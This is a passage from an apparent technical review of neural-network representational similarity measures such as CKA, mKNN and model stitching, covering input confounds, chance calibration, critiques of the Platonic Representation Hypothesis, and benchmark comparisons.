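| Rank correlation with similarity of image domains | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation with similarity of languages | −0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rank correlation with similar accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

The largest improvement came in the comparison across languages. The researchers fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each version with the original on text in that language. The original had been trained on more English than any other language, so they expected the Russian version to differ from it most, but ordinary CKA rated the two as highly similar. They attribute this to the Russian test sentences, which made the two models' representations look alike. Four languages are too few for the exact correlations to mean much, but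 the change in sign is still notable.

The last row is less encouraging. Correcting for the inputs barely helped CKA identify networks that would do equally well on corrupted images.

### What the correction can wrongly remove

A network may preserve some of the input geometry because it is useful. If two networks have both learned to keep the same useful differences between images, the correction attributes that similarity to the inputs and removes it. The drop from 0.95 to 0.72 may therefore include some real similarity. Cui and colleagues accept that researchers should keep the input structure in some neuroscience applications. They also consider ordinary CKA meaningful when all the networks and inputs belong to one domain, and expect the corrected version to give similar results there.

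The method assumes that a layer's Gram matrix is the input's plus another term. This is less plausible in deep layers, where the correction also helped less. In the test against random networks, neither version identified any trained pairs in the last four blocks. Subtracting the previous layer's similarity instead of the input's improved detection in deep layers, but it also removes the earlier layers' contribution.

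The correction can also fail to remove a confound. A single pixel hardly affects the pixel Gram matrix, so subtracting that matrix would barely reduce the effect of the giveaway pixels in Dujmović and colleagues' study. The subtraction also doesn't remove similarity that arises because both networks group images by category, since two photographs of dogs may have very different pixels.

### A competition to make models disagree

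In 2026, the Re-Align workshop at ICLR ran a competition that tested how much the choice of images could change CKA. According to the challenge page (Re-Align, 2026), entrants could pick either the 20 vision models with the most similar representations or 1,000 images on which the models differed most. The images had to come from ObjectNet or from the validation images of ImageNet, two large collections of labelled photographs. The score for a set of images was 1 minus the average pairwise CKA across about 141 models. According to the results page, there were seven submissions, with 81 attempts at choosing models and 90 at choosing images.

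The winning image set contained only dogs and their wild relatives. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes each representation as the average for its category plus a deviation from that average. When the images span several well-separated categories, the averages dominate the Gram matrix, and they are arranged similarly in competent classifiers. When the images come from a single category, centring removes its average, leaving only the deviations, as in the four-dog example.

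The entrants started with 6,250 images of 118 dog breeds and seven wild canids. They searched these for the 1,000 that gave the lowest average CKA across 25 models. On the official evaluation, the set scored 0.5544, which corresponds to an average CKA of about 0.45.

This figure combines the effect of using only dogs with the effect of the search, and the entrants give no score for randomly chosen dogs. Another entry, Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026), did almost as well, scoring 0.5447 with a deliberately varied set of 700 ObjectNet and 300 ImageNet images. Restricting the category is therefore not the only way to make models disagree. Even with only dogs, some agreement about categories should remain, because ImageNet labels the 118 breeds separately and its classifiers learn to tell them apart.

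*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), which presents the winning entries from both tracks, interprets the disagreement as a difference between architectures. Under this interpretation, convolutional networks group dogs by texture and background, while vision transformers rely more on pose and outline. Earlier research on texture and shape makes this plausible, but a low average CKA doesn't show which features caused it.

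### The same models on three sets of images

The model-picking track allows a more direct comparison, because the entrants scored the same sets of 20 models on different images. The next table lists the average CKAs from Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*.

| Set of 20 models | Imagenette (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Hidden official images |
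|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed designs, chosen on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Attention-based, chosen on both public sets | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mostly related convolutional networks | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Vision transformers, chosen by hand | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The two sets of models that looked most alike on Imagenette were the least alike on the official images. The entrants think different designs agree when there are ten easily separated classes and diverge when the classes are finer.

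That is probably part of the explanation, but the entrants had chosen the first two sets partly for their Imagenette scores, and scores selected for being high tend to fall on new data. Image quality matters too. The transformers scored higher on the official images than on CIFAR-100, whose tiny images have to be enlarged. The entrants suspect that enlarging them disrupts how transformers process an image.

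The inputs can change which architecture looks most uniform. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the winning Re-Align entry, scored 0.76 on the official images with a set of small, mostly convolutional networks. The entrants had expected transformers to win, but a transformer-only set scored just 0.49 and 0.39 on their two practice measurements, so they never submitted it. The hand-picked transformers in the table scored 0.70 on the official images, so the practice images may have exaggerated the gap. The winners suggest that small networks lack the capacity to develop different solutions, but they did not test this separately from the other differences between the models.

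### Is agreement on categories a real likeness?

If two networks both separate animals from vehicles, a score that reflects this shared division isn't spurious. In human and macaque brains, too, responses to animate and inanimate things differ more than responses to faces and bodies. A varied set of images is the right choice for testing whether two systems share these broad divisions. A set of dog images selected to produce disagreement would be misleading, because dogs all fall on the same side of the divisions being tested.

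A stronger version of this defence holds that a representation is a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the pattern changes with the test images and leaves out what the system is responding to. In their supplement, they cite an example from the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, in which one person thinks of a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people think of it differently.

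The defence works for claims about broad categories, but claims that networks share a representation are usually about more than broad categories. For those claims, a high score on ten easy classes is weak evidence, because almost any two good classifiers would get one.

Researchers who publish a score should therefore report where its inputs came from, how many there were, which categories they covered and in what proportions, and how they were resized or otherwise processed. They should also disclose whether anyone used the scores to choose the inputs or the models. Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets and sampling schemes, and running controlled experiments that manipulate a suspected confound when a conclusion depends on it.

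If the inputs have category labels, researchers can also report the two kinds of agreement separately, by computing one score from the category averages and another after subtracting each input's category average from its representation. For the dogs and vehicles, linear CKA would be 1 for the averages and 0 for the deviations, a difference that the single score of 0.997 doesn't show.

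## Do published claims that models converge survive these failures?

Some claims of convergence survive in a weaker form. The best-known is that networks represent the world more similarly as they become more capable. The evidence that more capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are most alike has held up fairly well. Whether the overall geometry of their representations is also converging is less clear, because the evidence depends heavily on how researchers correct for chance, and they still disagree about the right correction.

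### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and models supposedly recover more of the world that produced them as they get larger.

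They first measured 78 vision models. They grouped the models by how well they did on a set of 'transfer' tasks, then computed the average mKNN within each group on photographs of places. The more capable groups had higher scores, meaning the weak models differed more from one another.

The second measurement compared vision models with language models. The two kinds of model can't take the same inputs, so Huh and colleagues used images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, the score compares the image's nearest neighbours in the vision model with the caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that shared more neighbours with the image encoder DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

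Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. Larger models are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Finally, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger models, which would leave them fewer solutions.

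Some of the published evidence for convergence doesn't rely on similarity scores. In model stitching, researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, usually linear. Stitched networks often work well, even when one half processes images and the other text. But the connecting layer can stretch and rotate the representation, so stitching doesn't show that the distances between inputs are the same in both networks.

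This evidence does not establish the full hypothesis. Shi and colleagues point out that, in Huh and colleagues' idealised account, fully converged models would agree on all distances between inputs, but mKNN compares only lists of nearest neighbours.

### Why wide layers look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations have nothing in common. One is that larger models have wider layers.

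Suppose X and Y each have n inputs and d neurons, and every activation is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two representations have nothing in common. If n and d are large, linear CKA works out as follows:

1. Each entry of Y^T X is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. These average zero, but the square of the sum averages n. There are d² entries, so the numerator, ||Y^T X||_F², is about nd².
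2. Each of the d diagonal entries of X^T X is a sum of n squares and so is close to n. Together they add dn² to the squared norm. The remaining entries, roughly d² of them, behave like those in step 1 and add nd².
3. The squared norms of X^T X and Y^T Y are therefore both about nd(n + d). The denominator is the product of the two norms, so it is also about nd(n + d).
4. Dividing gives CKA ≈ d/(n + d).

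The score is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many neurons. In such wide layers, the inputs are nearly orthogonal to each other, so both Gram matrices are close to a multiple of the identity matrix and look alike.

Gröger and colleagues proved that width also inflates the score when two representations do share some structure. The next table gives approximate values for Gaussian data, as illustrations rather than measurements. The last column assumes the score would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

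| Neurons per input (d/n) | CKA with nothing shared | CKA when the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Two wide representations with nothing in common score far higher than two narrow ones with a real similarity. The range in the first column matches that of the models Gröger and colleagues later tested on 1,024 inputs.

Real layers don't spread their variance evenly, so their baselines are usually lower. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs: √(PR_X × PR_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and PR is the participation ratio of each representation on those inputs. Two layers with participation ratios of 100 have a baseline of about 0.10 on 1,024 inputs, however many neurons they have. A layer dominated by one massive activation has a participation ratio near 1,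 so its baseline is almost zero. A high score for such a layer is not due to chance, but it may reflect only that one activation.

The baseline for mKNN doesn't depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, the average score is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues used mKNN for their main evidence, so width did not inflate that evidence much.

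### Picking the best pair of layers

The other reason is depth. Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. A deeper model gives more layer pairs to compare, and the highest score that arises by chance tends to rise with the number of pairs.

If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of four would be about one standard deviation above the average. The highest of 16,384, the number of layer pairs between two 128-layer models, would be about four standard deviations above it. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of pure-noise models with 2 to 128 layers each and found that the maximum CKA did rise with depth.

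With about a thousand inputs, though, chance alone adds little to the highest score. A formula from Shi and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for bias-corrected CKA between unrelated representations with 1,024 inputs, so even four standard deviations is less than 0.01. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other, which reduces the effective number of comparisons. Differences in baseline between layers are probably a larger problem, because a search for the highest score can favour the layers with the highest participation ratios.

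### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when the inputs don't correspond:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum, as in the original analysis.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers, recompute every score and take the maximum again.
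3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Put the real maximum and the shuffled ones in order, and find the value τ that 95% of them do not exceed.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where s is the real maximum, or zero if s is below τ. A perfect score stays at 1.

The same shuffles give a p-value, which is the share of the shuffled and real scores that are at least as high as the real one. If two models are unrelated, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time.

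In the Gaussian example, calibration would return the scores in the table's last column to roughly 0.25 at every width. It works for any measure with a known maximum and needs no formula for the baseline. The search for the highest-scoring layer pair also has to be repeated on each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with depth.

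The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from one video, the shuffling has to preserve those groups.

### Debiased CKA

Researchers already had a way to remove the width effect from CKA. Much of the inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. These entries are large in every representation, so they overlap whether or not the models are related. The correction sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. Writing K and L for the results, k_i and l_i for their row sums, and ΣK and ΣL for the sums of all their entries, it computes

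H(K, L) = [Σ_ij K_ij L_ij + ΣK ΣL / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ_i k_i l_i / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L)). It averages zero for unrelated representations and can be slightly negative.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe recommended this correction in 2024 for comparing brains and networks. Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matched it on synthetic data. In 2025, Chun and colleagues proposed a different estimator for recordings that sample only some of the inputs and neurons. In the same test, this estimator stayed near its maximum at every width when the representations shared a signal. This isn't really a failure, because the estimator corrects for dependence between neurons, and the synthetic neurons were independent.

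Neither correction accounts for a search over layers, and neither applies to measures other than CKA.

### What remained of the trend

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the cross-modal analysis with 1,024 image–text pairs from the Wikipedia collection. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, for 204 model pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

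| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

These correlations show whether similarity grows with capability, not how high it is. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance, even by CKA. Vision and language models therefore do share some overall geometry, but calibration left much less evidence that better language models share more of it.

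Gröger and colleagues say that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase, which is a little strong for a correlation of 0.45. But the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models, and that correlation would not be statistically significant among 12 independent points. The choice of models also matters. When they computed the same quantity under another name, the RV coefficient, using only the DINOv2 vision models, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

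Debiased CKA's baseline is already zero at every width, so calibration should change it only slightly, yet the correlation dropped from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends of debiased CKA by at most 0.06. They measured trends within families of language models rather than across all of them, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the change they found was so much smaller.

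### The Aristotelian reading

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning they increasingly agree on which inputs are close together. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version. Models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true.

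They also argue that the models don't agree on how close the neighbours are. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a very narrow bandwidth was close to 1 before calibration and close to zero after it. This evidence is weak because, with a narrow enough bandwidth, the kernel table of almost any representation is close to the identity matrix, as in the two-cube experiment. A calibrated score near zero may then mean only that the kernel captured no distances.

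They caution that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they can report only whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence. They also note that nobody knows why neighbourhoods would converge when the overall geometry does not.

### Can calibration erase a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues challenged the contrast between CKA and mKNN. One of their arguments uses the fact that CKA can fall, in some constructed cases almost to zero, even when two models rank all distances in the same order. A low CKA with a high mKNN therefore doesn't prove that models agree only locally.

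They then checked whether this explains the real scores and found that it doesn't. For each of 136 pairs of vision and language models, they fitted the best straight line relating the two sets of squared distances. Allowing any increasing curve instead of a line explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch, or less, in the typical pair. Most of the remaining mismatch arose because the two models order the distances differently.

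Their objection to calibrating the maximum is more serious. The real maximum may come from one pair of layers and the shuffled maximum from another. Suppose one pair has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance threshold of 0.10, while another has a CKA of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.34. Calibrated alone, the first pair scores 0.33. But the calibrated maximum is (0.40 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or 0.09, because the second pair sets the threshold. If larger models tend to have one layer with a very high participation ratio, calibrating the maximum will lower their scores even when their other layers are becoming more similar.

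Shi and colleagues found that the threshold followed the largest baseline in four families of language models. The next table gives the rank correlation between model size and the maximum CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

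The trend survived in Pythia, where CKA rose by 0.024 per doubling of model size and the threshold rose by only 0.006. The calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families when the researchers used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, instead of the maximum. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This seems right, although their explanation is incomplete. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, to −0.88, although they had predicted it would not. They also had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend in those families to be statistically significant. Still, both groups' results show that a rising *uncorrected* maximum CKA is poor evidence of convergence.

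### Relations or distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) makes a different objection. CKA is global and uses the sizes of distances, while mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, so the contrast between their results could come from either difference.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap was well above chance after calibration, generally rose with model size, and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with mKNN.

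They then gave a shared link or neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the two models. The weight is exp(−δ/t), where δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two rescaled distances and t sets the tolerance.

| Tolerance t | Share of mKNN that remains | Share of tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

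Scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the decline alone proves little. If the mismatches follow an exponential distribution, all three rows for mKNN imply that the two models' distances typically differ by 15 to 20%. Whether this is a lot depends on how much the distances vary. The increase in scores with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank, which is better evidence. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

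The part of this conclusion about global structure is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so much of the tree is local. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. In nearly all model pairs, they found more of the other shared links than expected by chance, but they found no clear evidence that these links increased with model size.

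### How much do the neighbours agree?

Even the local agreement is modest. Koepke and colleagues had reported that mKNN between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of images. Shi and colleagues measured this on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs. With k = 10, the median score of their vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest, or from about one shared neighbour in eleven to fewer than one in a hundred.

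But the task also gets harder. The score tests much finer distinctions on the largest set, because an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 16,384 photographs than among 256. The chance baseline falls even faster than the score, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models scored about 2.3 times chance on the smallest set and 14 times chance on the largest. When the number of neighbours, k, grew in proportion to the number of images, the score hardly changed.

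The two results are compatible. Vision and language models match far more than expected by chance, but mostly on coarse distinctions, and most of an image's closest neighbours differ between them. Scores for pairs of language models that differed only in their random seeds stayed almost the same on larger sets, so very similar models can also match on fine distinctions.

### Do hard tasks force models to agree?

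Theory could support convergence even if the scores are unreliable. *Contravariance Theory* gives a more precise version of the idea that each task rules out some representations. For a given network design and layer, let m be the smallest number of neurons the layer can use while the network still solves the task to a given accuracy. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input is positive for some of the data and negative for the rest, and the next layer reads its output.

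If two ReLU networks match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, and the task needs m neurons in the earlier layer, then at least m neurons in that layer must match neurons in the other network one to one, apart from rescaling. This is because a ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove or move a kink. For example, if a task needs 600 of a layer's 768 neurons, at least 78% of the layer's neurons must have a counterpart in the other network.

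There are several obstacles to using this as support for the Platonic hypothesis:

- **It concerns networks that solve the same task.** The Platonic hypothesis also covers models that learn from different data for different purposes. *Contravariance Theory* notes this difference, expects much weaker alignment in the Platonic case, and describes the support for that hypothesis as mostly empirical.
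- **Real networks may have redundant neurons.** The paper argues that larger models keep improving, so their extra capacity must be useful. This shows that some of the extra neurons are useful, but not that few are redundant.
- **Training may favour the exceptions.** Training doesn't choose weights uniformly at random, so it could in principle favour the rare weights for which the match fails in earlier layers, though the paper sees no reason to expect this.

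In transformers, the match applies to the attention heads and the neurons inside each block, but not to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, the running sum that passes from block to block. Comparing those coordinates could therefore miss a match elsewhere in the network.

More data brings models together in some experiments but not in others. Shi and colleagues trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of the 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA at any of the finite sample sizes they tried. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. They also trained image networks with two different contrastive objectives, which teach a network to place related images close together. Even with 500,000 images, all 64 pairs failed their test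 for agreement on neighbours. This counts against the broadest version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which the training objective hardly matters, although small networks may not be a fair test of a claim about very large ones.

### Which failure threatens which claim?

| Claim | Main threat | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The overall geometry of vision and language models converges as they grow | Chance baseline and choice of layers | Open, since the answer depends on how researchers calibrate |
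| Capable models increasingly share nearest neighbours | Number of inputs and treatment of extreme activations | Survives calibration, but the agreement is coarse |
| Two language models have almost identical middle layers | Outliers | Weak if massive activations are present |
| Networks trained from different seeds learn the same representation | Dominance of the top components | Good for the largest directions, weak for the rest |
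| Models with similar representations think alike | The step from geometry to computation | Similarity scores alone can't support it |

Calibration corrects only for similarity that arises by chance. Shuffling doesn't change either model's own geometry, including its outliers. If two language models both produce a massive activation at the first token, shuffling one model's tokens destroys that match, so the shuffled scores are low and the real score stays high after calibration. The CKA of 0.99 between Qwen3 models of very different ability would probably pass this test easily, as would the scores inside the blocks of large image classifiers, which came from a few dominant images.

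Outliers also affect the cross-modal trends. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before computing similarity. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping for BLOOMZ and compared layers at mid-depth, both CKA and mKNN fell with model size instead of rising.

Dominant components are especially a problem for claims based on CKA. Two CIFAR-10 classifiers can get a high score if they share the ten or so directions that separate the classes, even if their remaining directions differ. It is fair to say that such networks converge on the classes, but they may not share a whole representation.

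The inference from similar geometry to similar computation is the hardest to defend, because no correction to the score can justify it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. Calibration addresses correlations that arise by chance, but it doesn't help if two models respond to different features that happen to occur together in the data, like the giveaway pixels that matched the class distances of an ordinary network. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account how models use their representations in tasks.

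The link that Huh and colleagues found between alignment and test results doesn't settle this either. Larger language models do better at both mathematics and text prediction, so alignment could rise with test results without contributing to them. Language models with a high CKA also often answer the same question differently. Some newer work therefore adds a functional test to the similarity score. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the hypothesis to models that predict how an environment responds to actions. It uses mKNN as a main measure and describes stitching as a rigorous test of whether one model's representation can replace another's.

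## Which measures and checks resist the failures?

No measure resists every failure. Outliers are the easiest to deal with, because a few points have a limited effect on a score that uses only the order of distances. Differences in what networks compute are harder to detect, because the tests for them require running the networks and can also give misleading results.

### Comparing only the order of distances

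Soares and colleagues propose two ordinal scores. The simpler one, the triplet similarity index, works as follows:

1. Pick three inputs and make one of them the anchor.
2. In each representation, check which of the other two inputs lies closer to the anchor.
3. Count an agreement if the answer is the same in both representations.
4. Repeat for every triplet, or for a random sample, and report the share of agreements.

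With corner a as the anchor, corner c is closer than b in the original rectangle, but b is closer than c in the stretched copy. The other two comparisons, b with d and c with d, agree. Two of the three comparisons also agree at every other corner, so the index is 2/3.

The second score, the quadruplet index, checks whether inputs A and B are closer together than C and D. It can detect a change in the relative size of two distant clusters, which may leave every triplet unchanged.

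When ties are rare, two unrelated representations score 0.5 on average, regardless of layer width or the number of inputs. The rectangle's 0.67 is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. By the paper's formula, about 18,500 random triplets are enough to estimate the index to within 0.01 with 95% probability, however large the dataset is.

### Moving 2% of the points

Soares and colleagues tested the effect of outliers using 1,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube and 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer. They moved 2% of the points by increasing distances in random directions and compared each altered set with the original.

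CKA, mKNN and CKNNA fell to nearly zero. CKNNA is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. SVCCA and PWCCA fell less, and the ordinal scores barely changed.

The ordinal scores are robust because most comparisons don't involve an outlier. If 20 of 1,000 points move, about 94% of the triplets contain none of them, so the triplet index can't fall below 0.94, however far those points move.

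mKNN's collapse is more surprising, since moving 20 points should change only a few neighbour lists. It happened because common implementations rank neighbours by inner product instead of distance. An outlier has a huge inner product with every point that lies in roughly the same direction, so it goes to the top of their lists. With 20 outliers in random directions, about ten have a positive inner product with any given point, which is enough to fill a list of ten neighbours. When neighbours were ranked by Euclidean distance, mKNN and CKNNA stayed near 1.

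The test didn't include Procrustes similarity, but the earlier calculation for CKA also applies here. As one typical point among 10,000 moves farther from the rest, NBS approaches about 0.01, so switching from CKA to NBS doesn't solve the outlier problem.

### What ordinal scores miss

Ordinal scores protect against a few outliers, but not against moving a whole subset of the points far away together. If the data have no clusters to begin with, moving a tenth of the points this way lowers the triplet index to roughly 0.86, and moving half lowers it to roughly 0.63.

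A dominant direction also still affects the quadruplet index, because it contributes most to the distances. In the earlier example where two representations share one of 100 directions, CKA was 0.90, and the quadruplet index would be roughly 0.75, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Ordinal scores also ignore any change that preserves the order of distances. Shi and colleagues show that CKA does respond to such changes, which is an advantage if later layers depend on the distances themselves.

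Soares and colleagues also compared image and label representations in three CLIP models. The ordinal scores rose with model size, but CKA fell between the medium and the large model. The researchers attribute this drop to the large model's wider representations, which have 768 dimensions instead of 512. That explanation is doubtful, because extra width normally raises CKA's chance baseline. The drop may also be correct, since higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more similar geometry.

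### Twenty-four measures on six tests

The broadest comparison so far is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that applies 24 measures to 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained differently. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

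The next table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on photographs. Jaccard similarity is a close relative of mKNN.

| What the score should reflect | CKA: BERT | CKA: ResNet | Procrustes: BERT | Procrustes: ResNet | Jaccard: BERT | Jaccard: ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
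| Share of random training labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a shortcut | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Amount of data augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

(The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. In the others, 1 means that the measure separates the groups perfectly.)

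No measure ranked first for all three types of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, but eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first for images, and another neighbour-based measure ranked first for graphs. Even the better measures were only loosely related to the networks' individual predictions.

The perfect scores for detecting shortcuts in ResNet-18 come from test inputs on which the shortcuts are random. A shortcut is an artificial cue that reveals the label, like the single pixels used by Dujmović and colleagues, and randomizing it breaks its correlation with the label. The scores therefore show that CKA can expose a shortcut after a researcher has broken this correlation, but not that it can do so on inputs where the correlation holds.

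Small preprocessing choices also matter. The benchmark includes two Procrustes measures that differ only in whether they first rescale each representation to the same overall size. On BERT, the version without rescaling scored 0.86 at detecting random training labels, while the version with rescaling scored 0.49. The size of the activations evidently carried information about memorisation, and CKA also discards overall size.

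Most of the benchmark's tests use only the last hidden layer, none involves networks optimised to fool a score, and its 24 measures don't include the two ordinal indices.

### Connecting one network to another

Model stitching, which supports some claims of convergence, tests whether the later layers of one network (the receiver) can use the output of another network's early layers (the sender). Researchers train only the connector between them, usually an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset). If the combined network is about as accurate as the receiver, they usually conclude that the two representations are functionally similar.

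Stitching can succeed where CKA gives a misleadingly low score. The two ways of computing XOR had a CKA of only 0.20, but an affine connector can join them in either direction without errors. The layer that copies the inputs had a higher CKA with each of them, yet no affine connector lets it replace either one. An affine connector can also undo the rectangle's stretch.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two main ways to train the connector. Task loss matching adjusts the connector until the combined network gives the right answers. Direct matching makes the connector's output as close as possible to the receiver's own activations.

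Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that the choice matters a lot. They repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues and also checked whether each layer's closest match within its own network was the layer itself. The table gives the success rates.

| Measure | Same network: ResNet-18 | Same network: transformer | Other network: ResNet-18 | Other network: transformer |
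|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Task loss matching, accuracy | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, size of the error | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |

Task loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. The connector between a layer and itself started as the identity map, which is a perfect match, but training moved it away from that solution.

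Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to recognise each receiver's normal activations. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate these from the activations that task loss matching produced. In these cases, the connector produced abnormal activations that happened to give the right labels. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

They also repeated two tests by Ding and colleagues on image classifiers. In the test that deletes components, accuracy under direct matching had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 with the loss of information, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. Procrustes, which Ding and colleagues had recommended, gave inconsistent results.

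### Stitching noise to a classifier

A successful stitch doesn't show that two networks use the same information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to classify grey handwritten digits, which it did with 99% accuracy, and another to classify plain patches of colour. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using only colour patches to train and test the connector. The combined network was 100% accurate at every stitching layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits.

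They obtained similar results in less artificial cases:

- A classifier of ten kinds of photograph, stitched in just before the last layer of a birdsong classifier, reached 88%. The birdsong classifier's own accuracy on birdsong was 78%.
- Random noise in separate clusters, one per class, reached 97% to 100% when they fed it into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier. In the first two positions they tried, it stayed below 5%.
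- A network stitched to itself could learn to call every digit by the next digit's name, especially in its later layers.

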